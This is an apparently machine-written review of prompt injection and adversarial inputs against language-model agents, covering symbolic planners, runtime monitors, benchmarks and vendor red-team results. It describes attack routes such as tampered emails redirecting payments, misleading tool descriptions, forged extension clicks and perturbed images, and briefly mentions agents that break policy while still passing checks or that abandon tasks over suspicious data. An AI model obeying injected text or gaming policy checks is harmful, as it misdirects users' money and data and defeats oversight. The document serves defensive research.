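# Adversarial inputs and prompt injection in language-model agents, and whether symbolic planning limits the damage

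## How agents turn text into actions, and what a symbolic planner adds

A language-model agent is a language model working in a loop with other software. It reads a request, uses that software to search an inbox, edit a file or send money, for example, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Much of the text it reads comes from people the user doesn't know, some of whom may mean harm. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets the model to follow instructions that neither its user nor its operator gave. An attacker can also do damage without instructions, by changing a name or number that the agent relies on.

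Researchers disagree about how to defend agents against prompt injection. Some train models to ignore planted instructions, or screen the text before the model reads it. Others commit the agent to a plan before it reads anything an outsider wrote, or have a separate program check each action against formal rules. Still others doubt that a fixed boundary can work, because the same action may be right in one context and wrong in another. Committing to a plan and checking actions both draw on symbolic planning, an older branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions using explicit descriptions of what each action requires and changes.

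Suppose a user asks an assistant to read her inbox and pay the electricity bill, but an outsider has tampered with one of the emails. Whether the power company gets paid depends on how the assistant turns text into a payment and what checks the payment must pass first.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and says every agent is built around the same loop. The program around the model combines the operator's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one prompt. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a structured request to outside software. For a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt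 and queries the model again.

In the bill-paying case, the model first calls a tool that reads the inbox, and the program appends the emails to the prompt. The model then picks out the bill and calls the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount. The bank's software returns a confirmation, and the model reports back to the user.

By the time the model chooses the payment, its prompt holds the operator's instructions, the user's request and every email in the inbox, all in one stream of tokens. Messages in OpenAI's interface carry role labels (system, developer, user, assistant, in falling order of priority) that signal how much weight each deserves, but the model itself has to follow this ranking, and models do so unreliably. Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the next one, because this reduces the computation needed for repeated queries, so a tampered email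 read at the first step is normally still in the prompt at the tenth.

### What the attacker can change

The outsider might change only the account number on the bill. The email then contains a false fact but no instruction, and an assistant that does exactly what its user wanted will pay the wrong person. This is an input perturbation, a term that also covers changed wording, swapped names and altered images. The outsider might instead add a sentence telling the assistant to send money elsewhere. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is in content the agent fetches. In direct prompt injection, the instruction is in the user's own turn.

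*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, also lists planted instructions and malicious data as separate routes of attack. The difference matters for defence because a filter that searches for instructions will not catch an email whose only fault is a wrong account number.

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text submitted for translation redirected the model. Willison, a software developer, compared the attack with SQL injection, where a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, and he hoped the same might one day be possible with language models. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely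 difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. By then, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) had introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions reach the model through text it reads, such as a web page or an email. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper demonstrated the indirect attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools.

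Most work on agents now shares a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out this model, in which the attacker writes at least some of the content the agent reads, knows how the system and its defences work, and can keep adjusting the attack. The attacker does not control the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. The operator's instructions and whatever the user types count as trusted, although a user who pastes in text from a web page breaks that assumption. Web pages, files, emails, tool results and the agent's stored memory are all untrusted. Kim and colleagues also consider insiders who can write directly to the agent's memory or plant a backdoor in the model, which is a stronger but less practical attack.

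### What a symbolic planner adds

A symbolic planner never reads an email. It works from a formal description: the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. In PDDL the payment might look like this:

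```
(:action pay
  :parameters   (?b - bill ?p - payee ?a - account)
  :precondition (and (unpaid ?b)
                     (issued-by ?b ?p)
                     (verified ?p ?a))
  :effect       (and (paid ?b)
                     (not (unpaid ?b))))
```

The assistant may pay bill `?b` into account `?a` if the bill is unpaid, payee `?p` issued it, and a check has shown that the account belongs to that payee. Afterwards the bill counts as paid.

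*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual mathematical form of a planning problem. It consists of a domain $D$ (the vocabulary of facts and the actions), a set of objects $O$, an initial state $s_0$ and a goal $g$. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that ends in a state satisfying $g$. The preconditions of each action $a_t$ must hold in the current state $s_t$, and the action produces the next state, $s_{t+1} = \gamma(s_t, a_t)$. In the example, the goal is `paid`, and no account is verified at the start. If `verify-payee` is the only action that makes `verified` true, every plan that reaches the goal must verify the account before paying into it, so the assistant does not have to remember that step.

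A symbolic planner helps even when nobody is attacking. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, to write PDDL problems and passed its output to a standard planner. This combination solved 78.0% of logistics puzzles, against 56.1% for Claude 4.6 and 42.3% for GPT-5.2 when they wrote out the actions themselves. The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on problems from the same benchmark. On a set of air-travel puzzles, the combination had almost no advantage, at 99.0% against 98.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

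But the planner guarantees only that the plan fits the description. If `verify-payee` compares the account number with last year's bills, it rejects the attacker's number, but if it uses the tampered email instead, the number passes and the planner returns a valid plan that pays the attacker.

The planner also needs a list of initial facts. In Jiang and colleagues' system, a language model writes these facts from a description in ordinary language and uses the planner's error messages to repair mistakes. The messages reveal a missing fact if the goal can't be reached without it, but they would not reveal a false fact that leaves the goal reachable, such as the attacker's account being listed as the power company's. An isolated planner, like the one in the defence system CaMeL, writes its plan from the user's request alone, so text in the inbox can't change the plan, but the agent still needs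 a source for the account number.

### Ordering rules and runtime monitors

A developer can impose the same requirement without a planner by writing a rule about the order of tool calls (a formal specification) and having a program (a runtime monitor) check each call before it runs.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, defines safety rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "until". It interprets the rules over finite sequences because an agent's plan ends. Translating "verify the payee before paying" as "no payment until a verification has happened" produces a rule that is too weak, because an assistant that verifies the power company's real account and then pays the attacker's has still obeyed it.

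The rule has to tie the two calls to the same account. Agent-C, a monitor that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a "before" rule that can do so. Applied to the bill, it amounts to

$$\forall t.\ \mathrm{tool}_t = \mathrm{pay} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t.\ \mathrm{tool}_{t'} = \mathrm{verify} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{account}_{t'} = \mathrm{account}_t \,\wedge\, \mathrm{result}_{t'} = \mathrm{match}$$

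This rule permits a payment only after the same account has been successfully verified. It doesn't limit the amount, so a careful developer would add a cap, which Agent-C's language also allows.

Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of the tool calls so far with their inputs, their outputs and the relevant state of the tools. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and checks whether the rules can still be satisfied. It does this with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. If the rules can no longer be satisfied, Agent-C blocks the call and the model has to generate another. The check allows for future calls because some rules depend on them. For example, a rule that every opened file must later be closed is not yet broken while the file is open.

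In the example, the assistant reads the inbox and proposes to pay the altered account. The trace contains no verification, so the monitor blocks the call. The assistant then tries to verify the altered account but gets no match, and a second attempt to pay fails too. What happens next depends on the model, which may find the right account, ask the user or give up.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof takes the rules as given and assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. Narisetty and colleagues place monitors like Agent-C in the tradition of the reference monitor, a security concept from the 1970s, which must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Checking every access may be the hardest requirement for a general-purpose assistant to meet,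 because a monitor on the payment tool can't stop a payment that the assistant makes through the bank's website in a browser.

### Test environments and measures

Many of the numbers in this field come from two environments that test different things. One of them, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tests agents against an attacker in simulated applications for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, with 74 tools in all. One of the banking tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing them within each application gave 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to over 900 pairs. The injected text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code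 then checks the application's final state to see, for example, whether money was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo yields three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task with no harmful side effect.
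- Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

A low attack success rate can make a weak agent look more secure than it is. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that this was because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after they began following the injected instructions.

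The other environment, tau-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024, *τ-bench*), has no injection attacker. It puts an agent in the role of a customer-service worker who has a set of tools and must follow a written company policy while serving a customer played by another language model. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A task counts as solved if the final database matches the annotated correct state. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, describes a later telecom domain in which the customer has tools too, and reports that some tau-bench tasks are still unsolvable or lack a single right answer.

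Because the score depends on the final database, an agent can earn full marks after breaking the policy on the way, for instance by changing an order before confirming who the customer is. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, separate the two outcomes. For each of $n$ tasks, let $R_i$ be 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $V_i$ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule and 0 otherwise. Then

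$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i, \qquad \mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i), \qquad \mathrm{USR} = \mathrm{SR} - \mathrm{SSR}$$

where SR is the success rate, SSR the safe success rate and USR the unsafe success rate. Sah and colleagues count three kinds of violation: a consequential action before the identity check, an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit consent, and the use of made-up identifiers or other data.

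Suppose an assistant is given 100 bill-paying tasks and pays the right company in 70 of them, but skips the required verification in 20 of those 70. Its success rate is 70%, its safe success rate is 50% and its unsafe success rate is 20%. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, so an assistant that refuses every request has 100% conformance and a safe success rate of zero. Papers also define "utility" differently. AgentDojo's benign utility doesn't depend on how the agent reached the result, while Kamath and colleagues count only tasks completed within the policy, so their figure is close to a safe success rate.

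### Reports from outside the laboratory in 2026

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. A month earlier, the firm Manifold Security had disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold showed that any other extension in the same browser could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, because the assistant did not check that the click starting one of its built-in tasks was genuine (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). This was a demonstration by researchers, not an attack on a victim. It required only a forged click and no injected text, so a model that ignored every planted instruction would not have prevented it.

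## How altered inputs change an agent's plans without giving it any instruction

The tampered electricity bill misleads the assistant with a false account number, but altered inputs can also cause errors without stating anything false. Language models plan worse when someone renames the actions and objects in a planning task, even though the description stays accurate and contains no command. Agents also make mistakes when someone adds a confusing tool to their list or slightly alters a picture on a web page.

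### Renaming a planning task

Much of the early work on renaming used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build the required towers. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark of planning problems for language models, includes a second copy of the puzzle that replaces the names of actions, objects and facts with misleading words or random strings. In the version printed in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "clear" (meaning that nothing is on top of a block) becomes "province". The rules still state what each action requires and changes, so a patient reader could solve the puzzle.

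To a symbolic planner, the two copies are the same problem. Let $f$ be a renaming that gives every symbol in a problem $P$ its own new name. Then

$$(a_1, \ldots, a_T) \text{ solves } P \iff (f(a_1), \ldots, f(a_T)) \text{ solves } f(P)$$

because the planner uses names only to check whether two symbols are the same. It looks for the fact that an action requires among the facts that currently hold, and "province" serves as well as "clear" for that.

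Early language models failed almost completely on renamed puzzles. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes one failure in which the model wrote ordinary Blocksworld actions instead of using the new names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answer to one such puzzle because its safety filter rated the exchange as possibly dangerous content. Words like "attack" probably triggered the filter.

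Newer models depend less on names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated) tested models on 360 new planning tasks from eight domains, first with ordinary names and then with random strings. With random strings, the number of tasks solved fell from 20 to 0 for GPT-4.1, from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, but only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scorpion Maidu, a leading symbolic planner, solved 234 either way.

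In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified the familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memory may account for some of its success. But it never did so in four of the eight domains, where it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with the random names.

### Names chosen to make the model fail

Random names are a mild test, because an attacker would look for the names that do the most damage. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, a study from November, measured how far performance falls in that case. They used three simple tasks. In Go To Object, an agent on a small grid must reach a particular object and declare that it has finished. In Unlock, it must pick up a key and then open a locked door. Blocks World is the stacking puzzle again. The models planned in four ways:

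- In direct planning, the model writes the whole plan in one go.
- In backprompting, a verifier checks the plan, and the model can use its feedback to try again, for up to three rounds.
- In ReAct, the model chooses one action, sees what happens and then chooses the next, as in the agent loop.
- In LLMFP, the model encodes the task as a formal optimisation problem and writes code to solve it with a formal solver.

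Each condition had 250 task instances. Before testing, a symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed instance was still solvable. The table shows the share of instances each model solved with the original names, with random English words, and with adversarial names, which were selected to cause failure.

| Task | Method | DeepSeek-R1: original | Random | Adversarial | o4-mini: original | Random | Adversarial |
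|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | Direct | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Unlock | Backprompting | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Unlock | ReAct | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Unlock | LLMFP | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Go To Object | Direct | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Go To Object | Backprompting | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
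| Go To Object | ReAct | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Go To Object | LLMFP | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Blocks World | Direct | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Blocks World | Backprompting | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Blocks World | ReAct | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Blocks World | LLMFP | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

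The worst results are on Unlock. With DeepSeek-R1, direct planning fell from 0.83 to 0.14, ReAct from 0.99 to 0.53 and LLMFP from 0.98 to 0.03. Random words had lowered LLMFP's score on the same task by only five points, so anyone who tested it only with random words would have judged it robust.

The damage elsewhere is uneven. Obadinma and Zhu emphasise falls of over 70%, but these occur in only about a third of the 24 combinations of task, method and model. ReAct with DeepSeek-R1 still solved 92% of Go To Object. On Blocks World, random words caused most of the drop in o4-mini's score with direct planning, and the adversarial names lowered it by only another four points.

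### Why the formal solver did not protect LLMFP

LLMFP can have a success rate of 0.03 even though its search is done by a solver that treats names as labels, because the solver works only from the language model's encoding of the task.

Let $E$ be the model's encoding step, which turns a description $x$ into a formal problem, and let $S$ be the solver. The pipeline's plan is $S(E(x))$. The solver's indifference to names protects this plan only if

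$$E(f(x)) = f(E(x))$$

In words, the model must encode the renamed description exactly as it would have encoded the original, apart from the labels. The solver can't enforce that. Suppose the model loses track of which strange word means "carrying" and leaves out the rule that the agent needs the key to open the door. The solver then finds, quite correctly, that the agent can walk straight to the door and open it. The plan is valid for the encoding and fails on the grid. (Errors of this kind also occur when nobody is attacking, since translating ordinary language into PDDL is hard in itself.)

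With DeepSeek-R1 and adversarial names, LLMFP did worse than direct planning on all three tasks. For both models, ReAct held up best on the two grid tasks and backprompting held up best on Blocks World. Both methods give the model feedback based on the task's real rules. The grid blocks impossible moves, and the Blocks World verifier rejects bad plans. An assistant that pays bills may get no such feedback until after it has sent the money.

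Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to propose an everyday name for each symbol, and it recovered most of the meanings, whether or not it had planned successfully with the names it was given. When it then planned with its own translations, its success rate was high again. This is better evidence that it had worked out the meanings than the translation grades are, because the model that graded the translations was lenient and accepted any common object as a match for "key". o4-mini gave similar results, with somewhat more errors.

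So DeepSeek-R1 had the information it needed but didn't reliably use it while planning. It also seems to have checked its reasoning much less when the adversarial names misled it. In Go To Object, phrases such as "wait" or "actually" appeared about 4 times per attempt when it was misled and about 34 times when it wasn't.

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini both date from spring 2025. Newer models cope better with random names, so they would probably do better here too, but it's hard to be sure because LLMFP also coped well with random words on Unlock.

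This attack also requires unusual access. Obadinma and Zhu assume the attacker can edit a planning file, a workflow definition or a tool specification before the agent uses it. They did not try to make the new names inconspicuous, so anyone who read the file would probably notice them. If the developer writes the tool names and the user writes the request, an outsider who can only send emails can't rename anything.

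### Reworded requests and crowded tool lists

In everyday use, agents choose tools and fill in their fields more often than they solve grid puzzles. Rewording the user's request affects this work less than some early figures suggested. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) rephrased 200 requests without changing their meaning, and the scores of nine models fell by 8–19%. But 70–90% of the errors were mismatches in a field's value, and most of these came from the scoring. For example, the answer key accepted "Miami, Florida" but rejected "Miami, FL".

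Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also found small effects in *AgentRobustBench*. They applied 22 kinds of change to 199 tool-calling tasks and tested 21 models, mostly open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Typos and rewording lowered every model's score by less than five percentage points.

Changes to the tool list did more harm. Adding a similar tool, or a second tool with the same name, typically lowered scores by 10 to 20 points. Misleading names and descriptions lowered them by about 40. In the typical failure, the model picked a tool whose name suggested that it was cheap or fast, even though its description gave a higher cost. Larger models were not reliably safer. The LoopTool model with 8 billion parameters lost 43 points, and the one with 32 billion lost 51. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 33. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on altered examples,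 which reduced its drop in score from 45 points to 33.

This matters for security because many agents now get tools from outside companies through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The supplier of a tool usually writes its name and description, so both are untrusted data. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description greatly increase how often models choose it over competing tools. A supplier could therefore get an agent to use its tool, or to send it data, with a description that looks like ordinary advertising.

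Routine changes to a tool list do much less damage. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, simulated the changes developers make when they update tools. On 300 dialogues, outdated or wordier descriptions lowered the score of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B by 1.3 points and renamed fields lowered it by 0.7, while adding a single tool with an overlapping description lowered it by 4.7. On a different test, with several kinds of change applied at once, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 86.5% to 84.0%. These losses are probably smaller than the 40-point loss in AgentRobustBench mostly because AgentRobustBench's worst cases contain misleading claims about which tool is better.

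Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair step. A program checks that each tool call has a valid tool name and the required fields, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the altered dialogues from 71.7% to 81.3%. But a well-formed call to an attacker's tool passes the check. The researchers warn that the repair step could even hide a malicious tool, and recommend checking where newly added tools come from.

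*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared changes at different stages of a tool call across seven models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average success rate was 97.9% on unaltered tasks, 91.8% with altered tool names and descriptions, 77.3% with altered requests, and 45.5% with altered tool results. Some of the altered requests were vague or self-contradictory, which explains why they did more harm than simple rewording. Some of the altered tool results were missing information that even a person couldn't recover.

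In a smaller experiment consistent with the renaming study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini solved 21 of 30 tasks with altered tool names, and all 30 when each name had a plain alias beside it. A developer who controls the tool list could easily add such aliases, but they offer no protection if the supplier writes them too.

### Altered images on web pages

A seller on a shopping site can choose his product's photo, though he can't edit the agent's tool list. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether control of one image is enough to manipulate an agent, using 200 attack tasks on simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The attacker could change each pixel of the image by at most 16 steps out of 256, which people generally don't notice, and the image filled less than 5% of the page. In some tasks the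 attacker wanted the agent to accept a false colour or price, and in others to take an action, such as adding the item to the cart.

The attack succeeded in up to 67% of tasks when the agent ran on GPT-4V, and in 31% when it ran on the newer GPT-4o. Both rates cover only cases where the agent could do the original task and started on the page with the altered image, so they overstate how often the attack would affect a shopper. Both models are now old, and current ones may behave quite differently.

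The 31% success rate depended on a captioner, a separate model that described each image in words before GPT-4o chose an action. The attacker knew this model's parameters, and 92% of its captions carried the attacker's message. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the success rate fell to 19%, and with no captions it was 10%. Planted text succeeded in 40% of tasks.

The captioner makes it harder to distinguish an input perturbation from a prompt injection. The image on the page contains no words, but its caption may contain a false description or text that works as an instruction. A filter that searches the page for planted instructions misses this text because the captioner generates it after the filter has run. To catch it, the filter would also have to check the captions.

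Wu and colleagues also found that an extra check on the agent helps only if the attacker can't alter the check's input. They added an evaluator, a model that reviews what the agent has done and can send it back to try again. When the evaluator received a clean caption, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When it received the tampered caption, the rate rose to 36%, because it approved more of the attacker's actions and sometimes rejected correct ones. A search procedure that scored several possible actions before choosing one showed the same pattern, with a success rate of 26% when the scoring model received clean captions and 38% when it didn't.

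Telling GPT-4o to trust the images over the text and to ignore suspicious instructions did not change the attack's success rate, and rewriting the untrusted text before the agent read it lowered the rate only to 27.5%. Having GPT-4o caption each image separately and override any text that disagreed brought the rate close to zero, but only for an attack aimed at the original captioner. An attacker who targeted GPT-4o's captions instead could get the intended message into 38% of them, so Wu and colleagues put the upper limit on attack success against this defence at 38%. The defence also needs a separate model call for every image, and 70% of the pages in their test had more than ten images.

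## The view that models can be trained and screened until injections rarely work

Companies that build language models put much of their defence against prompt injection into the model itself and into screening programs around it. They don't promise to stop every attack, and OpenAI, as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, has said that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The case for this approach is that attacks do far less harm if they work once in a thousand tries rather than once in twenty, and that the agent can still take on jobs whose steps nobody can list in advance.

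### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

One method trains the model to prioritize messages according to their role labels. In the training conversations, a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, and the correct response follows the higher-ranked one. Tool results rank last, so if an email retrieved by a tool contains an instruction to send money elsewhere, the assistant should treat the instruction as information about the email and continue its original task.

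The model can apply the ranking only if it can identify the source of each piece of text. Developers therefore use a technique called spotlighting to mark untrusted data, for example by enclosing it in delimiters or putting an unusual character between its words. An attacker may try to forge the markers, so StruQ, an early defence based on training, reserves certain markers for the developer's software and strips any copies from the untrusted text.

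StruQ also fine-tunes the model on attacked examples, as most later defences do. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe how this works for an agent. The agent first does a task with clean data, and the developer records its actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$. The developer then plants an injection in the data and trains the model to take the same actions anyway, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)\right]$$

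Here $H'_t$ is everything in the prompt at step $t$, including the injection once the agent has read it, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded action. The loss is low when the agent acts as if the injection weren't there.

SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input, which contains an injection. Training makes the response that follows the user's instruction more likely relative to the one that follows the attacker's.

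Some newer defences use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts the whole task and then receives a reward. In the version that He and colleagues tested, the reward for an attacked task is

$$r = U(1 - A)$$

where $U$ is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and $A$ is 1 if it did what the attacker wanted. An agent that ignores the injection but never pays the bill gets zero, and so does one that pays the attacker. Because the reward doesn't distinguish these mistakes, He and colleagues argue, agents can learn to abandon a task whenever the data look suspicious. That would be an acceptable response to a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and the model can simply refuse. But someone whose inbox contains an injection still wants her electricity bill paid.

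### Screening what the agent reads and does

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes two screens. Before the model acts on each tool result, probes check it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier blocks the model's proposed tool calls if they look dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode, which is now the default in Claude Code, its coding agent.

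Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But the misses are probably somewhat related, because an attacker who makes an injection read like ordinary business correspondence is also likely to request an ordinary-looking action.

Because attackers adapt, developers keep attacking their own models after training, a practice called red-teaming. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and it has built an automated attacker called Shade. Anthropic's tests in June 2026 included a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for reporting working attacks. Successful attacks can then serve as training data for the next model.

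### Attack success rates in coding, computer use and browsing

The Fable 5.1 system card gives separate results for coding, computer use and browser tests. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and each of 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. The browser test used 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All three models reasoned before acting. "Screens on" means the probes alone for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser.

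| Setting | Screens | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | Off | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.68% (27) | 0.30% (7) |
| | On | 2.05% (18) | 0.39% (11) | 0.09% (5) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Off | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 90.93% (40) | 19.47% (36) |
| | On | 12.80% (36) | 18.21% (40) | 15.76% (35) |
| Computer use | Off | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1) | 2.25% (4) |
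| | On | 0.07% (2) | 0.18% (1) | 1.46% (4) |
| Browser | Off | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 2.09% (7) | 0.28% (2) |
| | On | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

The browser results are the best evidence for the developers' view. Anthropic's browser products always run at least the probes, and with auto mode on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. But red-teamers had developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models or to the screens. Even for attacks of this kind, finding no successes in 110 scenarios does not statistically rule out a weakness in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

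The results for coding look much worse. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the attack success rate against the same Opus 5 model rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The lower figure therefore depended as much on the attacker as on Opus 5. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but it still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38, so the probes mostly slowed a persistent attacker.

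Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. It argues that real attackers don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and that each extra attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. This is a fair point about a company's private system, but a weaker one about a product on general sale, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it unobserved.

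Fable 5.1's coding results partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers any request flagged by a classifier that Anthropic runs to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for cybercrime. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered in the harder test, though these may have been easier cases because the classifier selected them. Still, Anthropic had reported in July that resistance to prompt injection was among the areas where Opus 5 improved most on Opus 4.8, so the classifier was sending requests to a model known to be weaker in this respect. Sonnet 5, which had no such fallback in the first test, had an attack success rate of only 0.30%.

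Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of 1,804 attacks chosen from its competitions because they worked on many models. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Most of the other models were between 24% and 53%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often in computer use, at 4.1%, and rarely in coding, at 0.3%, which reverses the order in the Shade tests. A developer therefore can't use either test alone to decide which setting is safe.

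Other companies have disclosed less than Anthropic. In March 2026 VentureBeat compared the published results for Anthropic's models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Only Anthropic reported how attack success rose with the number of attempts, or how it differed with safeguards on and off. For GPT-5.2, VentureBeat cited a test by the firm Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. Jailbreaks are a different attack from prompt injection, so this figure doesn't show how often injections succeed.

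Anthropic has released newer models since September. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Anthropic then published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

A low success rate for a single attempt can be misleading if the attacker can try many times. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in what they describe as coding environments. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

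If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P(k) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.047$, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real figure is only slightly lower for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others.

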